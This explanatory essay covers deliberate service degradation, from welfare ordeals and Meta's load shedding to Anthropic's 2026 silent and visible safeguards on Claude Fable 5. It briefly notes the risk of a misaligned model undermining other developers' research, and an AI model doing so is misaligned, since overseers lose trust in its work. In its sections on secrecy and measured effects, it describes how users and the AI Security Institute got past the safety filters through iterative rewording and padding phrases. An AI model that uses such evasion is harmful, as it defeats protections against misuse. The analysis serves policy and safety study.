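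*Targeting health subsidies through a non-price mechanism* (Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in Kenya on ways to distribute chlorine solution for treating drinking water. Some families accept free chlorine and never use it, but charging for it may exclude poor families who would. The researchers randomly assigned households to different ways of getting chlorine. According to IFPRI, a food policy research institute, these included a partly subsidised price and free vouchers that households had to exchange for chlorine every month.

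The vouchers excluded 88% of the households that would have accepted free chlorine but not used it, and few of those that would have used it, according to J-PAL's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*. Suppose 100 households accept free chlorine and 40 use it. Vouchers would discourage about 53 of the 60 non-users, so if all the users continued, they would make up 85% of the households collecting it. This closely resembles Nichols and Zeckhauser's first example. Redeeming a voucher each month is about equally annoying for both groups, but a family that doesn't use the chlorine gains almost nothing from collecting it.

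The third study had the opposite result. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) examined the closure of 118 US Social Security offices from 2000 onwards. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide whether an applicant's condition is serious enough to qualify. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. The agency did not choose offices at random, but the timing of each closure appeared effectively random, and applications in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

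After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%, so the share of applicants who succeeded fell by about 7% (0.84/0.90 ≈ 0.93). Each postal area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer recipients per quarter. This suggests that nearly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with about half of all applications before the closures. The effect was largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings, and it lasted for at least two years.

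Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the remaining offices, where the wait grew by 4.8 minutes and processing took 3.4 days longer. They attribute 42% to other burdens of changing offices and only 4% to the longer drive to the nearest open office, which added about 10 minutes on average. If lost time alone deterred people, those at the margin of applying must have valued their time at about $100 an hour. That seems very high for people with low earnings, so many of them may have given up because it had become harder to get help.

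### Why the results differ

| Study | Burden | Who dropped out | Effect on targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, first test | Having to apply in person | Mostly better-off families | Better |
| Indonesia, second test | A longer journey or both spouses present | Rich and poor about equally | No clear change |
| Kenya | Collecting chlorine every month | Mostly families who would not use it | Better |
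| United States | Less help and more congestion | Disproportionately people who would have qualified | Worse |

The burdens required different abilities. Almost anybody can exchange a voucher, but a disability claim means filling in detailed forms about medical tests, treatment and past jobs. Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model gives the opposite result if the burden is mental effort that people with less ability find harder. An illness that qualifies someone for benefits may also make the forms harder to complete, so the burden can be heaviest for the people the programme is meant to help.

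But paperwork can't be the whole explanation. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in which researchers helped people in the United States apply for food assistance. The additional recipients were healthier and received smaller benefits than the usual ones, so the ordinary procedure seems to have discouraged mainly people with less need. These people may have had less to gain, much like the families in Kenya who did not use chlorine.

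Expected gains also mattered in Indonesia. Many better-off families probably assumed they would fail the asset test, so even a short trip didn't seem worthwhile. The ordeal worked together with the test, because without the test a richer family would have had a much better chance of receiving the money and more reason to make the trip.

The burden people already faced may also matter. In Indonesia, replacing no application with a simple one discouraged the families with least to gain, so the next increase in burden had fewer such families left to discourage. Americans applying for disability benefits already had to submit extensive paperwork before the closures made the process harder.

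Finally, whether targeting improved depends on who should get the benefit, which data on who stopped applying can't settle. By the government's standards for who deserves benefits, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only people with the most severe conditions deserve benefits, the closures had a net positive effect.

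### Making a service worse to keep it running

Degrading a service can also let it serve more people. If too many requests reach a website at once, its servers may slow down until almost nobody can use it. Engineers can prevent this by load shedding, which usually means rejecting some requests so that the servers can complete the rest. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method, "graceful feature degradation", which Meta chose for Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. This method reduces the load by switching off less important features for everybody. For example, Facebook might show comments in the order people wrote them instead of using a model to rank them.

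Defcon has three levels of degradation, designed to cut a product's computing demand by 5%, 10% and 20%. If each request needs 20% less work, the same servers can handle 25% more requests, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. On 27 October 2022 an unexpected surge in demand for Facebook coincided with the busiest part of the day. Staff switched on the first level at about 6:35 in the morning and the next at about 7:15. By about 8:00 the surge was over and they restored the missing features.

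Meta tests the system on randomly chosen groups of between 0.01% and 2% of users, comparing them with people who have the normal service. When it applied the strongest level to a whole product, comments and other interactions fell by 5% and time spent in the app fell by 11%. This is a drawback for a company that wants people to keep using its products, but a government that imposed an ordeal might regard the 11% drop as the purpose. The two kinds of degradation are not completely separate, however, since part of the computing power Meta saves may come from people giving up and doing something else.

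The randomized comparison makes the estimated effects on users fairly reliable. Meta's staff also say the system has averted dozens of overloads, but no such comparison supports that claim.

Meta also had to decide in advance which features people could do without. It kept message sending and dropped details such as whether the recipient was online. An operator that slowed everything down equally would also reduce the load on its servers, but it would needlessly make the essential functions worse.

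### Limiting a use rather than a group of people

Suppose a public library offers free internet access and finds that people downloading films are leaving too little capacity for job applications. A daily data limit would work much better than making everyone wait ten minutes to log in, because films use far more data than application forms. The wait would hardly trouble someone who can leave a film downloading all afternoon, but someone trying to send an application during a lunch break might give up. The data limit restricts something that the unwanted use needs and the wanted use does not. Damaged goods and Nichols and Zeckhauser's low-quality housing depend on the same principle.

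If no such difference exists, the provider has to rely on people's willingness to accept a nuisance. This works only if the intended users have more to gain than other people, relative to how much the nuisance bothers them. In Kenya they did, but the opposite is often true. A trader who could resell free chlorine at a profit might be more willing to collect it than a family that needed one bottle. A fixed limit for each household would stop most of the reselling without making anybody wait.

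The burden should also be one that money can't easily remove. If people can hire someone to stand in line or complete a form, the rich can pay to avoid the ordeal while everyone else still has to go through it. A provider can partly avoid this by helping people who find the process difficult, as the Social Security offices did. A form that takes ten minutes with help may still discourage someone with little to gain, without stopping a person who can't read well.

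People also have to know about the degradation before they decide whether to use the service. Customers in Naor's model can see the queue and leave. Someone who doesn't know that a service is worse than usual will keep using it and get less from it. Hidden degradation can therefore reduce the load on the provider, but it can't make the right people choose to stay. This also applies to usage limits and weakened answers in AI services.

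A fall in total use is not enough to show that degrading a service has worked. If the Social Security Administration had counted only applications, the closures would have appeared to cut its work by a tenth, and it would have missed that they mostly discouraged people who qualified. A provider can test for this by exempting a random group of users from the nuisance and comparing who uses the service and for what, as the Indonesian researchers did with the distance to the registration site. If the nuisance excludes wanted and unwanted users in equal proportions, a lottery could achieve the same reduction without wasting anyone's time.

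## Degraded service in AI products

In June 2026 Anthropic degraded service for users of Claude Fable 5 in two ways. It sent requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when it did. It also gave deliberately weaker answers from Fable 5 to users who asked for help developing frontier language models, without telling them. After a day of public criticism, Anthropic promised to make this second restriction visible too.

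### The silent design

Anthropic disclosed the practice in a 319-page document about the model. The revised Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mainly describes the replacement, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text. The restriction covered requests about building the systems used in pretraining, training a model across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It gave three examples of how it might weaken the answers:

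- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity while it writes, which pushes its answers towards or away from a certain kind of behaviour.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often new ones added to the model. The provider can use it to make a variant that is worse at one task without retraining the whole model.

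Weakening a single skill is difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and led to what looked like distress. The version it launched did not increase this apparent distress, but that is weak evidence that the damage was limited to the intended skill.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said its filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead, but did not mention the development of language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the episode, calls this omission misleading. The criticism is fair because anyone who read only the announcement would have concluded that every restriction came with a notice.

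### Visible fallback and the reversal

The visible design starts with a classifier. For cybersecurity, this is a simple detector that checks Fable 5's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. If a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees which model answered. Software that calls Fable 5 through the API receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has arranged a fallback.

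Anthropic deliberately made these filters broad so it could launch sooner. At first, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes a spokesperson who apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Requests about developing frontier models would now also fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

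In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained why it had originally hidden the filter. People can probe a visible filter to find out what triggers it, so the provider has to make it robust, which takes time and usually means blocking more harmless requests. A hidden filter can be narrower, so Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false alarms.

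### Would Fable 5 have sped up less careful developers?

Anthropic's safety argument was that Fable 5 might help other companies build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The argument works only if Fable 5 speeds up such companies noticeably more than the models they could already use.

Anthropic's own tests give mixed support for a special restriction on AI research. After extensive internal use, Anthropic judged that the underlying model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, and it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI. thezvi notes that these findings are in tension with the restriction. The two are compatible, because a tool can save a competitor weeks of work without replacing anybody.

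How much a competitor would lose by falling back to another model depends on the task. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Opus 4.8 13.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 5.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers work in a command-line environment, they scored 84.3%, 82.7% and 83.4%, respectively. Losing Fable 5 would therefore slow some engineering work considerably and barely affect the rest.

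The claim about weaker safeguards is harder to defend, because the filter responds to the subject of a request, so a laboratory with excellent safeguards would get the same weakened answer as one with none. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the company argued that a ban does little to stop those most willing to break it. According to thezvi, Anthropic later clarified that foreign adversaries were the main target. Such users can hide who they are, which is a good reason to filter by subject, but doing so also restricts many people who are not the target.

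### Does secrecy make evasion harder?

Secrecy probably helps against evasion. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes an attack, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, that repeatedly rewrites a request based on whether the filter flagged the last version. A visible notice provides the feedback this attack needs. Within days, users were posting about rewording ordinary research questions to get past the filter, for example by adding "for safety reasons" every few words, although thezvi thinks most of them were joking.

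But an attacker can still detect weakened service by measuring its quality. Suppose Fable 5 completes 80% of a developer's test tasks at full strength and 60% when Anthropic weakens it. If Anthropic shows a notice, the developer can tell from one request whether a given wording triggers the filter. Without notices, the developer would need about 80 tasks for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. That makes evasion much slower, but a company with thousands of automated tests could still do it. Many tasks in AI development, such as making a training program run faster, have results that are easy to measure.

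Someone who asks a single question cannot run such a test. Secrecy therefore delays well-equipped developers, who were the stated concern, and leaves individual researchers unable to tell what happened. Both parts of this argument appear in the essay's comments, where one reader expects Chinese laboratories to learn the pattern within hours and another doubts that they could recognise weakened work without having seen the full version.

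Another question in the essay is why Anthropic did not use the same method against hackers, if secrecy is so effective. One possible answer is that mistakes would be more dangerous in that case, because a defender who asked the model to check a program and received a deliberately poor search might conclude that the program was safe.

### Can users trust the answers?

Critics mainly complained that nobody could tell whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or a deliberate one. This problem remains even when few requests are affected. Suppose, adapting an example from thezvi, that Anthropic weakens 0.03% of requests, but 3% come from people who have reason to worry that theirs will be weakened. Then 99% of these people's requests get a full-strength answer, but they still can't rely on the answers they get. thezvi concludes that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less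 harm.

He also points out, in Anthropic's favour, that every developer trains its models to avoid some subjects, and that users usually can't see the effects. But training changes the model for everybody, so outsiders can test it and publish the results. A filter that weakens answers to particular requests may not affect those tests at all, only the person who needs help.

Silent degradation also makes unsafe AI harder to detect. Anthropic's risk assessment includes the possibility that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. If providers sometimes deliberately weaken their models' help with such research, a developer who notices suspiciously bad work can't tell whether company policy or the model's own misbehaviour caused it, and may ignore a real warning sign.

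Secrecy also removes a source of corrections, because users can't report a filter's mistake if they don't know they triggered the filter. Anthropic provided buttons and a form for reporting visible fallbacks as mistakes.

### Does the restriction catch honest researchers?

Safety researchers were among those most worried, because much of their work resembles developing frontier models. They train models to behave well, study how training changes them and build tools to look inside them. According to the essay on silent safeguards, its author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the restriction.

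Their uncertainty shows that the boundary was unclear, but not that the filter crossed it. Direct evidence appeared only after the reversal. One reader of the essay reported being downgraded to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The reader added that the work was high quality and that they would not have noticed the change without the notification.

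Anthropic's figure of 0.03% of traffic doesn't show how often the filter was wrong. If three requests in 10,000 concern frontier development and the filter catches exactly those, it affects 0.03% of traffic and makes no mistakes. If only one in 10,000 does, and the filter catches 90% of those but also flags two harmless requests in 10,000, it still affects about 0.03% of traffic, but about seven in ten of the weakened answers are responses to harmless requests.

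The estimate for organisations has a similar weakness. For a provider with 300,000 customer organisations, 0.1% would be 300. Few companies train frontier models, so a group near that size would have to include many that don't.

### Does Anthropic gain commercially?

Anthropic benefits if its rivals can't use its best model to catch up. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argues in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the secret restriction looked more like an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead than a safety measure. His strongest evidence is that Anthropic handled biology and hacking openly and hid only the restriction that affected its competitors. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, quoted by Goldman, said that Anthropic would keep using the model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of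 power would grow.

Anthropic's explanation, that hidden filters can be narrower, accounts for part of the inconsistency. Anthropic also quickly stopped hiding the restriction, which it would have had less reason to do if secrecy had been the main commercial benefit. But it kept the restriction itself, along with whatever advantage that gives. Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

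A company worried about safety would keep rivals away from its best model, but so would one worried about competition, so we can't infer the motive from the restriction alone. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic exempted developers with demonstrably strong safeguards or accepted a comparable limit on its own use. The 14-day wait it announced in November does limit its own use, but is much milder than indefinite exclusion. thezvi considers the commercial motive legitimate. He may be right, but a company with that motive should not ask people to judge the restriction as if it were purely about safety.

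### Measured effects and errors

Nearly all the measurements concern the visible filters, and most come from Anthropic.

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| All Fable 5 sessions, early data | Fewer than 5% involved a fallback | Does not separate mistakes from correct blocks |
| About 440 simulated investigations of misuse | More than half of conversations fell back | Another AI played the user |
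| ExploitBench: 410 attempts to exploit known flaws | The filter flagged 407 | No attempt to evade the filter |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: programming tasks | 20.9% of attempts fell back | Some tasks may really involve security |
| Biology filter after an update in August | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Anthropic's own testing |
| Silent design | Estimated to affect 0.03% of traffic | No known rate of missed cases or false alarms |

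When the fallback triggers, it removes much of Fable 5's hacking ability. In a test based on flaws in Firefox, Fable 5 without safeguards wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. In ExploitBench, however, the filter triggered only after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 may have done some preparatory work by then.

Determined users can partly get past the filter. Within a few hours, the AI Security Institute found a way to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its method sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, though it could not reliably complete one. In over 1,000 hours, an external programme that paid people to find weaknesses produced no method that worked across tasks. Three days after Anthropic published those results, the US government, which had learned of another bypass, issued the order that led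 Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

The effect on harmless work varied. Fable 5 scored almost the same as the unrestricted model on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs (80% against 80.3%), but lower on Terminal-Bench (84.3% against 88%). If the Terminal-Bench attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 had matched that model's average score, the loss would have been about 1.1 points instead of 3.7. The fallbacks may have happened on the tasks where the stronger model helps most, or changing models halfway may have wasted some of the work. With only 445 attempts per model, the difference could also be largely chance.

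Biology provides the clearest sign that the first filters were too broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing and would let people ask many more ordinary questions, such as what a laboratory result means. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. The successor model, Fable 5.1, still has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

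There is no known evidence that the silent restriction slowed a competitor or that the visible fallback reduced real attacks, which were their intended effects. The silent restriction was in place too briefly to have had a detectable effect on anyone's research programme. Anthropic could still test it in a laboratory by giving engineers the same tasks with the full model, the secretly weakened model or Opus 4.8. Their completion times would show how much each restriction slows the work, and their guesses about which model they had would show how well the weakening stays hidden.

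### Limits on use when capacity is short

Anthropic had degraded its service for a different reason in March 2026, when demand for Claude threatened to exceed its computing power at busy times. Subscribers have a usage allowance for each five-hour session and another for each week. The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours* reports that Anthropic reduced the session allowance between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, the middle of the working day on the US east coast and the afternoon in much of Europe. The weekly allowance stayed the same.

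Suppose a five-hour session allows 100 units of work at quiet times and 60 at busy times. At busy times, a programmer who uses 20 units an hour runs out after three hours and has to wait two hours or pay extra. Someone who uses 10 units an hour needs only 50 for the whole session, so the lower limit doesn't affect them. Anthropic expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, and it advised users to run large background jobs outside busy times.

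This is a sensible way to save capacity because it mainly affects heavy users, many of whom can move their work to less busy hours. It doesn't affect overnight jobs, but it may considerably harm a programmer in Paris who needs help before an afternoon deadline.

Users could see how much of their allowance they had used, but they could not plan around the restriction because Anthropic did not publish how many tokens a session contained or exactly how it calculated the limits. The 7% was also a forecast, so it does not show how many people moved their work, bought more usage or went to a competitor.

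Limits of this kind do little for safety. They restrict how much people can use a product at certain hours, regardless of what they use it for, so an attacker can wait until the afternoon.

Capacity also affected access to Fable 5. Anthropic originally planned to include the model in its paid subscription plans only until 22 June. The free plan did not include it, so free users had weaker models than paying customers, though they could find this out before choosing a plan.

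### Suspected quality cuts

Users often suspect that a provider has made a model worse to save money. Goldman reports that Anthropic received many complaints earlier in 2026 after it quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that developers said made it perform worse. The complaints are evidence that many people noticed something, but they don't show how much quality fell or why.

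An ordinary user has little chance of measuring a modest decline in a model's performance. An unchanged model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and people remember frustrating failures better than routine successes. If a model's success rate falls from 80% to 75%, a tester needs about 1,100 tasks before the change and 1,100 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a programmer compares a dozen tasks from this week with a dozen from last week, any difference will mostly be due to chance.

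Independent testers could run the same tasks every day, at busy and quiet hours, and publish the results. They would have to use the product that customers use, because a test through the API may miss changes to an app's hidden instructions, its memory or the tools it gives the model. If the scores fell, the testers couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the company had cut costs, introduced a bug or made a change that helped with other tasks.

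The silent restriction on Fable 5 probably made such suspicions harder to answer. Many people on social media claimed that Anthropic was weakening far more than 0.03% of requests, but they had no evidence that could distinguish deliberate changes from bad answers. Before June, Anthropic could have replied that it never secretly weakened answers. Once it had announced that it was doing so, even for a day, a denial became less convincing. A provider could recover some credibility by attaching to every answer a record of the model used and any intervention, and by letting outside auditors check those records against its servers.

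### Delay and friction as help for the user

A provider may also make an assistant slower or less convenient to prevent overreliance, the term researchers use for accepting an AI's mistakes. Overreliance differs from heavy use, since a person can consult an assistant all day and check every answer, or ask a single question and follow bad advice.

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019), Park and colleagues found that people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when it took longer to answer. The delay may have given them time to form their own view, which they could then compare with the algorithm's answer.

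In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of delaying or limiting access to an AI's suggestions, in an experiment with 199 people who used the AI to help make decisions. One version made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, these measures made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

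People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. These designs also helped people more if they enjoy demanding thought, so the users most likely to accept an answer without thinking may gain the least. A commercial provider faces an additional difficulty because its customers, unlike participants in an experiment, can leave for a faster assistant.

Neither experiment shows whether friction would make people use an assistant less over weeks or months. A user might give up on a slow assistant, or do something else while it works and then accept its answer without reading it. The type of friction probably matters more than its length. The hints in the Turkish classroom experiment left pupils part of the work to do themselves, whereas a user can wait through a half-minute delay without doing any of the work.

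This also makes delay a weak defence against deliberate misuse. A doctor with a patient in the room may abandon an assistant that takes 30 seconds longer to reply. An attacker who sends requests automatically can run many in parallel, so they hardly notice the wait.
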